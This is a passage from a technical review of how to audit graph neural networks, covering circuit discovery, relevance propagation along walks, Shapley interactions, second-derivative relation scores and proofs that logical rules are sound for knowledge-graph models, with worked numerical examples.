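Here z_i and z_i′ are neuron i's values on the original and corrupted graphs, L measures the difference between the two predictions, and the derivative measures how sensitive L is to neuron j. If neuron i changes from 2 to 5 and the derivative is 0.1, the score is 0.3. Another version applies Integrated Gradients between the two graphs, which takes more compute.

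MINAR averages the scores over all nodes and graphs, then takes the absolute value. A connection that scores 0.3 on one graph and −0.3 on another therefore gets zero, even if it matters on both. To build the circuit, MINAR takes the highest-scoring connection and, of all the paths from input to output that contain it, adds the one with the highest total score. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring connection not yet included, up to a chosen number of times. Unlike some earlier methods, this always produces a circuit that can run as a network by itself.

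He and colleagues first studied the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node. At each step, a node adds the length of each edge to the neighbour's current distance and keeps the smallest result:

d_v ← min_u ( d_u + w_uv )

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeatedly updating each node's distance from the source. If a node's two neighbours are at distances 3 and 5, and the edges to them have lengths 4 and 1, the node's new distance is the smaller of 7 and 6. A GNN that takes the minimum of its messages can perform one such update step per layer. He and colleagues trained a two-layer GNN on graphs of up to six nodes, with an L1 penalty on its weights, and tested it on graphs of up to 200 nodes.

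MINAR found a circuit of 10 connections in a network of 18,240. By itself, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing it raised the error to about 21,871, so the circuit is both sufficient and necessary. It also matches the smallest circuit that earlier theoretical work predicted. Four more networks trained from other starting points had circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons.

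This is strong evidence about the network, but it was an easy test for MINAR because the L1 penalty had already pushed most of the unneeded weights towards zero. Just choosing the connections with the largest weights found the same circuit.

After 1,000 rounds of training, the network already predicted well on the large test graphs, but the circuit MINAR found at that point had 73 connections. The number fell to 31 after 2,000 rounds and to 10 by 3,000. Good predictions on unfamiliar graphs therefore do not imply that a network has a circuit small enough to read.

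### A shortcut that the test set missed

He and colleagues then trained a GNN on two tasks at once, the shortest distance and whether a node can be reached from the source within two steps. The standard method for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source's neighbours, then their neighbours. The network classified every node in the test set correctly, but the circuit, with 11 of its 18,432 connections, shows that it did not run a separate search. It calculated the answer from its internal value for the distance:

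output = −0.2927 × (internal distance) + 2.6463

The output is positive, meaning "reachable", when the internal distance is below about 9.04. This works on the test set because every node except the source starts at a distance of 1,000, and nodes the source can't reach keep a high value. But the formula implies the network would classify a reachable node as unreachable if the edges leading to it were long enough. He and colleagues point out that even a large test set of unfamiliar graphs did not reveal the shortcut.

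### Seven algorithms in one network

In a harder case, He and colleagues trained one GNN on seven graph algorithms: breadth-first and depth-first search, Dijkstra's and Bellman–Ford for shortest paths, Prim's for the cheapest tree that connects all nodes, and two that find nodes or edges whose removal would split the graph. The network's shared part has 99,712 connections. On graphs of 80 nodes, its accuracy ranged from 36% for depth-first search to 98% for breadth-first search.

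Each circuit's score was the harmonic mean of its necessity and sufficiency. The printed formulas would reward circuits that are neither necessary nor sufficient, but this is presumably a notation error, since the text describes both measures correctly. On most tasks, attribution patching found better circuits than choosing the largest weights did. But a simpler score, the gradient of the same difference in predictions with respect to each weight, often did better still.

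Circuits for related algorithms shared many connections, even though each circuit contained less than 1% of all connections. Dijkstra's, Prim's and Bellman–Ford formed one group, and depth-first search and the two splitting tasks formed another. This sharing could explain why training on similar tasks together improves performance, according to He and colleagues.

The overlap is weaker evidence that the network uses the same algorithm for related tasks. Dijkstra's and Bellman–Ford have the same inputs and correct outputs here, so one procedure could serve both. For the two splitting tasks, the corrupted graphs differ from the originals only in the nodes' position labels, which don't affect the correct answer. The scores for these tasks therefore identify connections that respond to the labels, and some of the overlap with depth-first search may come from processing the same labels. He and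 colleagues mention changing the edges as another option for such tasks.

All of these networks are small. The attention studies used GATs with two or three layers and graph transformers with one or two, while GITIII-scale has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the larger MINAR network has connections. Circuits in such models are harder to find because of their size, and also because a neuron in an ordinary network can respond to several unrelated concepts. The L1 penalty encouraged the Bellman–Ford network to give each quantity its own neuron. In large models, researchers try to solve this problem with feature dictionaries.

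## Can a prediction be divided into pairwise and many-body parts?

A GNN computes its messages for pairs of nodes, but its prediction can depend on three or more nodes in a way that no sum of pairwise terms reproduces. Physicists call this a many-body interaction. A list of edge scores can't show such interactions, so several methods divide a prediction into parts for single nodes, pairs and larger groups.

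### How pairwise messages produce many-body effects

One round of message passing is enough to create many-body terms if the node update is non-linear. Suppose a node receives messages of 2 and 3, and the update squares their sum, which gives 25. Squared separately, the messages would give 4 and 9, so the remaining 12 depends on both neighbours together. For this reason, even a single-layer GNN is not equivalent to a model of pairwise terms, as Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*.

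With a second round of message passing, a third node can affect the message itself, as ball 3 did in the first section. That network was linear, so the effect was the same wherever the other two balls were. In a non-linear network, the effect can depend on their positions.

Take three nodes in a chain, A–B–C. The message between two nodes is the product of their states, and each node adds the messages it receives to its own state. If all three start at 1, then after one round A is 2 and B is 3, so the second message from B to A is 6. The table shows what happens when one node starts at 0 instead:

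| A | B | C | Second message from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B produce 4 of the 6 by themselves, and the other 2 require all three nodes. An auditor who reads the message as a relation between A and B would credit all 6 to that pair.

### Passing relevance back along walks

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which divides a prediction among walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes that follows the edges of the graph, with one node for each stage of the network from the input to the last layer. The same node can appear twice in a row, because a node usually keeps part of its own state.

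The method extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the prediction and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron k shares its relevance R_k among the neurons j that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_jk:

R_j = Σ_k ( z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k ) · R_k

The sum over k adds up everything that reaches neuron j, so the result no longer shows which route the relevance took. GNN-LRP leaves out that sum and keeps a separate score for each route:

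R_jk… = ( z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k ) · R_k…

This form assumes one neuron per node. When a node has several neurons, the method computes the shares neuron by neuron and then adds them up within each node.

For example, let the chain A–B–C start at 1, 2 and 3, and let each node add its neighbours' states to its own in each of two rounds. After the first round the states are 3, 6 and 5, and A's final state is 3 + 6 = 9. GNN-LRP divides the 9 in four steps:

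1. It gives 3 to A and 6 to B, their contributions in the second round.
2. It divides A's 3 into 1 from A's starting state and 2 from B's.
3. It divides B's 6 into 1 from A, 2 from B and 3 from C.
4. It adds up the walks that visit the same set of nodes.

| Nodes visited | Walks and their relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A→A→A (1) | 1 |
| A and B | B→A→A (2), A→B→A (1), B→B→A (2) | 5 |
| A, B and C | C→B→A (3) | 3 |

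The 3 in the last row is not a three-body effect in the same sense as the 2 in the earlier example. This network is linear, and A's final state is always twice A plus twice B plus C, so changing C has the same effect whatever A and B are. GNN-LRP assigns the 3 to all three nodes because it treats the edges as the input, and C's state reaches A only if both edges exist. Treating edges as the input makes sense for molecules, where an edge's strength depends on the distance between two atoms, so a walk over two edges depends on the positions of three atoms. In a citation network with fixed edges, a high three-node score may mean only that information travelled two steps.

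Schnake and colleagues prove that the contributions of groups of edges add up exactly to the prediction if the network's functions are piecewise linear and scale with their inputs. Biases, the constants that most networks add at each layer, break the second condition. Schnake and colleagues also found derivatives too noisy in deep networks, so GNN-LRP uses LRP's propagation rules instead.

The choice of rule affects how relevance is divided among the inputs. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022) gives a common rule that multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2. With γ = 0, they receive 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the contributions count as 6 and −1, so the inputs receive 2.4 and −0.4. The shares add up to 2 in both cases, so a correct total does not show that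 the individual shares are right.

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If 42 atoms all exchange messages, a three-layer network has 42⁴ walks, or about 3.1 million. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find the most relevant walks in polynomial rather than exponential time. The search is exact for walks between neurons and approximate for walks between nodes.

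### Two liquids and a protein

In *Peering inside the black box*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024) applied GNN-LRP to coarse-grained models, which speed up molecular simulations by replacing groups of atoms with single beads. The energy of the beads must account for the missing atoms, which makes many-body terms more important. For liquid methane and water, they used one bead per molecule and trained two GNN designs, PaiNN and SO3Net. They grouped the walks into two-body and three-body contributions to the energy. A negative contribution stabilises the arrangement by lowering its energy.

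The two-body parts mostly matched what physics predicts. In all four models, beads repelled each other strongly at very short distances. In water, they attracted each other at about 3 Å, the distance of the nearest neighbours. The contributions also faded to zero at long distances, but this is weak evidence of learning because both designs force messages to fade out at a fixed cutoff.

The three-body part was close to zero for methane, as expected for molecules that attract each other only weakly. For water it was substantial and depended on the angle between neighbours. The best evidence that water needs three-body terms came from a separate model with only pair energies, which reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles in water. This comparison doesn't rely on GNN-LRP.

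PaiNN and SO3Net both reproduced the distances between molecules, and their relevance curves were similar. Bonneau and colleagues conclude that the two networks learned the same underlying energies. The agreement is encouraging, but the networks shared training data and an explanation method, so a bias in the data or the method could appear in both networks. For methane, PaiNN had a slight attraction between neighbours and SO3Net had none, which Bonneau and colleagues attribute to SO3Net's shorter cutoff.

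Energy can be divided into two-body and three-body parts in more than one way. If three beads have a total energy of 6, each pair could contribute 2, or each pair could contribute 3 and the triple −3. Physicists can settle the division by measuring an isolated pair, but a liquid contains none. According to Bonneau and colleagues, some of the three-body walks in water probably corrected for pair terms that were too strong. The two-body curve may therefore differ from the energy of two isolated water molecules.

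They also studied NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, representing each amino acid as one bead. The pairs that stabilised the folded protein were mostly contacts within its helix and sheets. One pair in a sheet was destabilising, which makes chemical sense because it joined a charged amino acid to a water-repelling one. The protein can fold in two ways, and the relevance scores showed which sheet was still unstable in each, in agreement with earlier simulations.

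Finally, Bonneau and colleagues changed one amino acid at a time in the trained model. Replacing the leucine at position 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilised the whole helix and also sheet contacts that did not involve position 30. A model that added up fixed pair energies could not produce the effect on those sheet contacts. Laboratory experiments had already shown that this position matters for stability, but the researchers did not compare the size of the predicted change with a measured one.

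### Accurate models with unstable simulations

Esders and colleagues used GNN-LRP to test whether PaiNN and another design, SchNet, had learned four principles of chemistry. They defined the interaction strength of atoms i and j as the share of all absolute relevance that belongs to walks W containing both:

s_ij = Σ_{W containing i and j} |R_W| / Σ_W |R_W|

In the chain with starting states 1, 2 and 3, the strength between A and B is 8/9 because it includes the walk from C. Walks restricted to A and B make up only 5/9. This pairwise score therefore includes many-body effects by design. It also ignores signs, so two walks with relevances of 5 and −5 make a pair look strong even though their relevances cancel.

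| Principle | Result |
|---|---|
| Strength depends on the elements and on the property predicted | Found |
| Properties of the whole molecule need a longer range than energy, which adds up over its parts | Found, with one exception |
| Strength falls as a power of the distance | Violated |
| Strength differs between pairs at the same distance, depending on nearby atoms | Found |

The first principle held, but SchNet and PaiNN differed in the details. When predicting energy, bonded nitrogen atoms had the strongest interaction in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. Esders and colleagues could not determine which was more accurate.

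Range here is the longest distance spanned by any walk with at least a thousandth of the strongest walk's relevance. In both SchNet and PaiNN, it was about 4 Å for energy and 7 Å for the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, which depends on the whole molecule. The exception was the molecule's dipole moment, where the range was 6.3 Å for SchNet and 4.2 Å for PaiNN.

The third principle failed because of how these networks pass messages. Atoms exchange messages directly only within the cutoff, so more distant atoms can influence each other only over several steps. The number of walks between two atoms falls exponentially with distance, and so did the interaction strength.

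The evidence for the fourth principle is weaker than it looks because the published formula compares all pairs at the same distance, whatever their elements. A model with purely pairwise forces would also show a spread if carbon and oxygen attracted each other more strongly than two carbons did.

Esders and colleagues then trained five versions of PaiNN on a small peptide of 42 atoms. They varied the number of layers and chose the cutoff so that the two multiplied to 15 Å. They used each network to run 30 simulations of 2 million steps and counted a run as unstable if the energy left a set range, usually because an atom had broken away. The last column gives the spread in strength between pairs at the same distance, in powers of ten:

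| Layers | Cutoff (Å) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Unstable runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 22 of 30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 of 30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 0 of 30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 4 of 30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 11 of 30 | 1.70 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks had the same force error, but the one-layer network failed in most simulations and the two-layer network in none. Esders and colleagues point out that interaction strength in the one-layer network stopped falling beyond about 5 Å, which is chemically implausible. For the five-layer network, they suggest the cause was instead the spread, which exceeded a factor of 10,000 at some distances. These diagnoses are reasonable, but they were made after the simulations, and neither measure alone separates the stable networks from the unstable ones. All five networks also violated the power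 law, including the two that never failed.

A more controlled comparison used two three-layer networks in which every atom exchanged messages with every other, but messages faded smoothly with distance in only one of them. Their force errors were similar, at 0.163 with fading and 0.159 without. In the network without fading, interaction strength rose again at long distances, and 24 of its 30 simulations were unstable, compared with 1 of 30 for the other. This is good evidence that GNN-LRP can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the prediction error. A stronger test would predict the stability of many new networks from their interaction strengths before running any simulations.

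### Shapley interactions

Shapley interactions, which come from game theory, divide a prediction by changing the nodes' features instead of following walks. Write ν(T) for the network's output when the nodes in T keep their features and every other node gets a fixed baseline value. The Möbius interaction of a set S is the effect of S beyond the effects of all its smaller subsets:

m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) ν(T)

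The interaction between A and B is ν(AB) − ν(A) − ν(B) + ν(∅). Khodagholi and Yousefi used the same calculation for modifications to the two strands of an siRNA.

In the chain where messages are products, a baseline of 0 gives m(AB) = 4, m(ABC) = 2 and zero for every other set. In the linear chain, the same baseline gives 2 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, with no interactions. GNN-LRP assigned 8 of that total of 9 to groups. The two methods define a many-body part differently, so an auditor can't compare their results directly.

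With n nodes there are 2ⁿ interactions, too many to read. The Shapley value reduces them to one number per node by dividing each interaction equally among its members. In the product chain, A and B each get 4/2 + 2/3 = 2.67, and C gets 0.67. Shapley interactions are a compromise between the full list and one number per node. The auditor sets a maximum group size, and the method shares any larger interaction among the permitted groups. If the maximum is two, the three-body interaction of 2 is shared among single nodes and pairs. A table of pairwise Shapley interactions can therefore contain many-body effects, and there are several competing rules for sharing them.

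The exact calculation normally requires running the network on all 2ⁿ combinations of a graph's n nodes. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid most of these runs with GraphSHAP-IQ. After ℓ rounds of message passing, a node's final state depends only on nodes at most ℓ edges away. If the prediction is a weighted sum of the final states, a set of nodes can have a non-zero Möbius interaction only if they all lie within ℓ edges of a single node. GraphSHAP-IQ computes those interactions and uses them to calculate Shapley interactions of any size.

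In a chain of 30 nodes with two rounds, each neighbourhood contains at most five nodes and so has at most 32 subsets. That requires at most 960 runs, compared with about a billion for all combinations. For a real molecule with 30 atoms, Fumagalli and colleagues needed 7,693 runs. The interactions highlighted its nitro groups, which chemists associate with the toxicity the network was predicting.

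The method has three conditions:

- Neighbourhoods must be small compared with the graph. In a dense graph or a deep network, one neighbourhood can contain every node, and the cost returns to 2ⁿ.
- The steps that combine the nodes' final states into a prediction must be linear. If the network squares the total, for instance, nodes at opposite ends of a molecule interact. For classifiers, GraphSHAP-IQ explains the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities.
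- Masking must not change a node's state from outside its neighbourhood. Fumagalli and colleagues replace node features and leave the edges in place, which meets this condition.

The result is exact only for the chosen baseline, and another baseline can reverse its sign. Suppose a network multiplies the features of two nodes, 2 and 4, to get 8. With a baseline of 0, the output is 0 unless both nodes are present, so the pair's interaction is 8. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend using the average feature over the graph, which here is 3. The output is then 9 with neither node present, 6 with only the first and 12 with only the second, so the interaction is 8 − 6 − 12 + 9 = −1.

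Replacing nodes with the average also fails when all the nodes have identical features. The replacement changes nothing, so every node and group scores zero even if the network depends heavily on how the nodes are connected. Removing the nodes would avoid this, but Fumagalli and colleagues note that GNNs often perform poorly on isolated fragments.

### When a relation joins a region to itself

The Relation Network's design allows its pairwise function g to use only one of the two image regions it receives, in which case its output for a pair describes a single region.

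Lerman and colleagues looked for such cases with Taylor-CAM, their method based on second derivatives. If F is the network's output and region i has the feature vector x_i, the effect of region j on the importance of region i is

S_ij = Σ_m ∂/∂x_jm [ Σ_p x_ip Σ_k ∂F/∂x_kp ]

The bracketed term is the importance of region i. It weights each of the region's features p by the output's sensitivity to that feature, summed over all regions k. The outer derivative measures how this importance changes with the features m of region j.

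In one study, researchers trained a Relation Network on Sort-of-CLEVR, a dataset of simple images of six coloured shapes, with questions such as which shape is closest to the red one. They then showed ten people the strongest interactions for 15 examples, without the questions. The participants identified the type of question 59.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and the shape it concerned 34.7% of the time, compared with 16.7%. The interactions were therefore plausible, but the study did not test whether changing the highlighted regions altered the network's answers.

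Second derivatives can also produce interactions that come only from softmax. Suppose two regions each independently add 1 to the score for an answer, and the only alternative has a score of 0. The probability of the answer is 0.50 with neither region, 0.73 with either one and 0.88 with both. The interaction is 0.88 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.50 = −0.08, although the regions' effects on the score are additive. Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this by explaining the scores before softmax.

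Lerman and colleagues found that many of the Relation Network's strongest interactions joined a region to itself. They had set each grid cell's score with itself to zero, so these interactions were presumably between neighbouring cells that covered the same part of the image. This suggests that the network used its pairwise function partly to process individual objects.

In response, they added a small network h that processes each region by itself before g compares them. It receives the region's features o_i, its position c_i and the question q:

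f( Σ_i,j g( h(o_i, c_i, q), h(o_j, c_j, q), c_i, c_j, q ) )

They report that this change reduced the self-interactions and raised accuracy from 89% to 94%. The improvement is consistent with their diagnosis, but h also makes the network larger and deeper, which alone could improve accuracy. A fair control would add the same number of weights to g instead.

The average strength of the top interaction, which Lerman and colleagues treat as a measure of relational reasoning, also rose from 0.914 to 6.87. But this measure depends on the scale of the features. Making a network's features ten times as large and the next layer's weights a tenth as large would leave its predictions unchanged but make S_ij ten times smaller.

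## Can learned relations be stated as rules that always hold for the model?

Most of the audits described so far examine one prediction at a time or average a score over a test set, so their conclusions cover only the inputs the auditor tried. A logical rule can cover every input, including untested ones. Researchers have studied such rules mainly for networks that work on knowledge graphs.

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled edges between entities. The fact in(Oxford, England), for example, is an edge of type "in" from Oxford to England. Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers train GNNs to predict the missing facts. A person might fill some of the gaps with a rule:

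in(x, y) ∧ in(y, z) → in(x, z)

∧ stands for "and", so the rule means that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. Rules of this form, with a list of conditions and one conclusion, belong to a logical language called Datalog. The conditions can require two entities to be different but cannot require a fact to be absent.

A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts each fact that the rule derives. Soundness is a strong form of sufficiency because, once the rule's conditions hold, the prediction stays the same whatever other facts the dataset contains. Fidelity scores check sufficiency only on a sample of changes to the input, and symbolic regression fits its formulas to only a sample of the network's messages. A proof of soundness covers every possible dataset, but it compares the rule only with the network, so a sound rule can still be false about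 the world.

### How an unrelated fact breaks a rule

The relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), introduced in 2018, is a popular GNN for knowledge graphs. It has a separate weight matrix for each type of edge. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, analyse a version in which each layer updates node v by

h_v′ = σ( b + A h_v + Σ_c B_c Σ_u h_u )

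Here h_v is node v's vector, c runs over the edge types, and u runs over v's neighbours along edges of type c. The model learns b, A and the matrices B_c during training. The function σ never decreases as its input grows. In most layers it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Morris and colleagues predict relations using a graph with one node for each pair of entities that share a fact. Each node's vector has one entry, called a channel, for each relation, and a channel starts at 1 if the corresponding fact is known. Edges join nodes that share an entity. After the last layer, the network predicts a fact if its channel reaches a threshold.

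One example uses the rule capital(x, y) → in(x, y) and a simplified network with one layer and a threshold of 0.5. A known "capital" fact for the pair (x, y) adds 1 to that pair's score for "in", and each neighbouring pair with a "hosted" fact subtracts 0.3.

| Known facts | Score for in(Paris, France) | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| capital(Paris, France) | 1 | Yes |
| The same, plus hosted(Paris, 1900 Olympics) | 0.7 | Yes |
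| The same, plus hosted(Paris, 1924 Olympics) | 0.4 | No |

Hosting the Olympics has no bearing on whether Paris is in France, but adding the second hosting fact makes the network stop predicting that it is, so the rule is unsound. The network would still get all of these cases right if no capital in the test set had hosted the Games more than once.

### Proving that a rule holds, or that none can

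Testing cannot cover infinitely many datasets, so the proofs use the signs of the weights. If every weight that affects a channel is zero or positive, the channel is monotonic, meaning that adding facts can never lower its value. Morris and colleagues also identify some monotonic channels that depend on negative weights, for instance where two negative weights cancel.

For a monotonic channel, the auditor only has to run the network on the smallest datasets that satisfy the rule's conditions. The "capital" rule needs two runs, one on capital(a, b) and one on capital(a, a), because x and y could be the same entity. Any dataset to which the rule applies contains one of these two facts, possibly with different entity names. Renaming entities does not change the score, and adding facts cannot lower it. The rule is therefore sound if the network predicts the conclusion in both runs, and otherwise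 any dataset on which it fails is a counterexample.

Another method proves that every rule with a given conclusion is unsound. For a two-layer network, the auditor picks a starting vector y for a new node and an edge type for each layer, then computes the new node's effect on a node two steps away:

effect = B₂ ReLU( B₁ y )

B₁ and B₂ are the two layers' matrices for the chosen edge types. If the effect on a channel is negative, the auditor can attach enough copies of the new node to push the score below the threshold of 0.5. For example, if the rest of the score is 4 and each copy contributes −0.3, 12 copies lower the score to 0.4. This works whatever conditions the rule has, because the auditor can attach the copies to any dataset that satisfies them. Morris and colleagues call such a channel unbounded. They search for these channels by trying 1,000 random combinations of starting vector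 and edge types. A single negative result proves that a channel is unbounded, but a search that finds none doesn't rule it out.

### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

Morris and colleagues trained two-layer R-GCNs on three standard benchmarks and on datasets with planted rules. They planted the rules with LogInfer, a framework that applies chosen rules to an existing knowledge graph and adds the resulting facts. The existing graphs came from WordNet, a database of English words, and Freebase, a collection of general facts. Some datasets contained hierarchy rules, R(x, y) → S(x, y), and others contained symmetry rules, R(x, y) → R(y, x). In two "super-hierarchy" datasets, most of the facts to be predicted followed from simple rules.

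Every output channel of every R-GCN was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of the models. Yet their accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.7% on the six datasets with only hierarchy or symmetry rules. On the benchmarks, it was 94.0% for WN18RRv1 (from WordNet), 68.4% for FB237v1 (from Freebase) and 60.4% for NELLv1 (facts that a program collected from web pages).

This is good evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee rule-like behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the rules fail in practice. A rule is unsound whether it breaks half the time or only when an entity has thousands of odd extra facts. The proof shows that adding some number of nodes will break a rule, but not that real data contain those nodes. It also allows any graph the network could process, although turning pairs into nodes produces only some of those graphs. A rule could therefore be unsound under the proof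 and still hold for every real set of facts.

### Training for sound rules

Morris and colleagues tried two changes to the training. The simpler one sets every negative weight to zero after each training step, which makes all channels monotonic. They call the result an MGCN. On the planted datasets, it recovered many of the rules at almost no cost:

| Dataset | R-GCN accuracy (%) | MGCN accuracy (%) | Planted rules sound for MGCN (%) |
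|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.87 | 98.75 | 100 |
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95 | 100 | 100 |
| WordNet, super-hierarchy | 99.66 | 99.67 | 98 |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.21 | 97.47 | 54 |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03 | 98.11 | 91 |
| Freebase, super-hierarchy | 98.87 | 99.67 | 52 |

These datasets suit a monotonic network because none of their planted rules has exceptions. Morris and colleagues therefore made other datasets that mix ordinary rules with rules such as R(x, y) ∧ ¬S(y, z) → T(x, y), where ¬ means "not". Adding an S fact can make the conclusion T(x, y) false, so a monotonic network cannot learn such a rule.

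The second change to the training is a compromise. After each pass through the data, it sets the weights closest to zero, positive or negative, to exactly zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels is monotonic. The table gives the results for WordNet with a mixture of hierarchy rules, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Planted rules without exceptions that are sound (%) |
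|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 89.0 | 0 |
| More than 0% of channels monotonic | 79.5 | 0 |
| More than 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
| More than 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| MGCN | 66.9 | 52 |

Here, using the MGCN to get sound rules lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points, and about half of the rules it could have learned are still unsound. On a second mixed dataset, the MGCN found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were correct. Morris and colleagues infer that it had learned the rules without their exceptions.

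The MGCN was more accurate than the R-GCN on the three benchmarks, with the largest gap on NELLv1 (92% to 60%). Part of the gap probably comes from the threshold, since few of the examples used to set it involved pairs that the network could score. The R-GCN was slightly ahead on two of the three benchmarks when compared on validation data with a measure that needs no threshold.

A sound rule describes the model faithfully but can be false about the world, so having more sound rules is not necessarily a good sign. The MGCN for FB237v1 had 13,640 sound rules with a single condition. Under one of them, any sport featured at an Olympic Games is the "administrative parent" of those Games, which is nonsense because that relation normally joins a region to the larger region governing it.

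### Networks that average their messages

The 2024 analysis covers models that add up the messages from a node's neighbours. The original R-GCN could instead average them. Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied this version in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*. They kept all weights non-negative, so that only averaging could cause a new fact to lower a score.

Suppose a network labels someone an author if the average of the "publication" labels among their neighbours is at least 0.5. A person whose only neighbour is a publication has an average of 1. Adding two neighbours without that label lowers the average to 0.33, so the network no longer labels them an author. The rule "anyone with a neighbouring publication is an author" is therefore unsound for this network, even though no weight is negative.

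Morris and Horrocks prove that this severely limits the rules such networks can follow. They consider a broad class of rules without negation, whose conditions can include having at least n neighbours of a certain kind. Any sound rule in the class follows from simpler sound rules that mention only the node's own labels and the types of edge it has, not what is at the other end. This is because adding enough unlabelled neighbours makes the labelled ones contribute almost nothing, so a prediction that holds however many are added doesn't depend on the neighbours' labels. For rules that predict relations, the simpler rules can mention only facts about the same two entities in the same order, as in R(x, y) ∧ S(x, y) → T(x, y).

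Rules in this form are easy to check because each needs only one run of the network. The table gives averages over five networks per dataset. The counts leave out any rule that follows from a shorter one. A rule without conditions applies to everything. LUBM is a synthetic dataset about universities, and the task is to label its nodes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, any weights (%) | Accuracy, non-negative weights (%) | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
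|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 2 |
| WordNet, hierarchy | 99.5 | 99.8 | 22.6 | 0 |
| WordNet, symmetry | 99.4 | 100 | 0.4 | 0 |
| WordNet, mixed hierarchy | 86.2 | 71.6 | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 1 | 0 |

On the symmetry dataset, the networks predicted the facts perfectly, but almost no rule was sound, because a symmetry rule reverses the order of the entities. All the planted symmetry rules had been sound for networks that used sums instead of means. The search on the WordNet datasets covered every rule of the permitted form, so the zero for WN18RRv1 means that no rule of that form is sound. The search covered only rules with at most one condition for FB237v1 and two for NELLv1, so those networks may have more sound rules than the table shows.

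The rules without conditions are absurd. One rule learned on LUBM is that everything is a publication, and one learned on FB237v1 is that any two entities the network can compare are siblings. Morris and Horrocks attribute the first to publications in LUBM having no incoming edges. The network evidently learned to label a node that receives no messages as a publication. With non-negative weights, no further fact can lower a node's score for that label, so every node gets it. The restriction that makes the rules provable therefore helped to produce this one. A network with negative weights could have learned to withdraw the label.

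### Rules that pass through a third entity

The rule about places at the start of this section cannot be sound for any of the networks above that predict relations. If the only facts are in(Oxford, England) and in(England, UK), no fact contains both Oxford and the UK, so the pair has no node and the network cannot predict anything about it.

The original R-GCN could score any pair. It computed a vector for each entity and combined two of them with a scoring function called DistMult:

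score(x, z) = Σ_k h_x[k] · r[k] · h_z[k]

Here r is a learned vector for the relation. Swapping x and z leaves the score unchanged, so a network that predicts in(Oxford, UK) must also predict in(UK, Oxford).

Other scoring functions avoid this symmetry, but Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, prove a further limit. It applies to networks with non-negative weights that take the maximum of their messages and use a scoring function that never falls when its inputs rise. For these networks, a rule that passes through a third entity can be sound only if a broader rule is sound too, such as

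in(x, y) ∧ in(w, z) → in(x, z)

This broader rule derives in(Oxford, France) from in(Oxford, England) and in(Lyon, France). The network computes the vectors for x and z separately, so it cannot check whether the two facts share a middle entity. An auditor can know this before training, whatever accuracy the network later reaches.

### Predictions that no short rule covers

A sound rule guarantees certain predictions, but the network may make many others. A set of rules is complete if it derives every fact that the network predicts. For networks that take a maximum, the same 2025 paper proves that some finite set of rules is both sound and complete. An auditor could in principle find this set by listing every candidate and checking each one, but the number of candidates grows so fast that this is rarely practical. For networks that average, such a set may not exist. Morris and Horrocks describe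 an averaging network that labels a node whenever at least half of its neighbours have the label, and they show that no formula of first-order logic, a much richer language than Datalog, can express this behaviour.

A sound rule can also include conditions that the network doesn't need. If capital(x, y) → in(x, y) is sound, it remains sound with the added condition that x hosted the Olympics, even if the network doesn't use that fact. Datalog rules only derive facts, so they cannot explain why a network rejects one.

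Morris and Horrocks can always construct a sound rule for a single prediction by an averaging network. The rule lists the node's labels, its neighbours and their labels, and so on for as many steps as the network has layers. It also limits the number of neighbours at each step, so that extra neighbours can't dilute the average. On LUBM, these rules had a mean of 25 conditions. Using a short rule wherever one was sound reduced the mean to 11.

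On average across the five networks, short rules covered all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions. This coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the rule that everything is a publication covers every correct prediction of a publication. One network left 72 correct predictions without a short rule, while the other four left 10 each. One of the long rules, which explains why a network labelled a node as a department, has 1,914 conditions. It is provably sound, but it does little more than describe that department's surroundings and would rarely apply to any other department.

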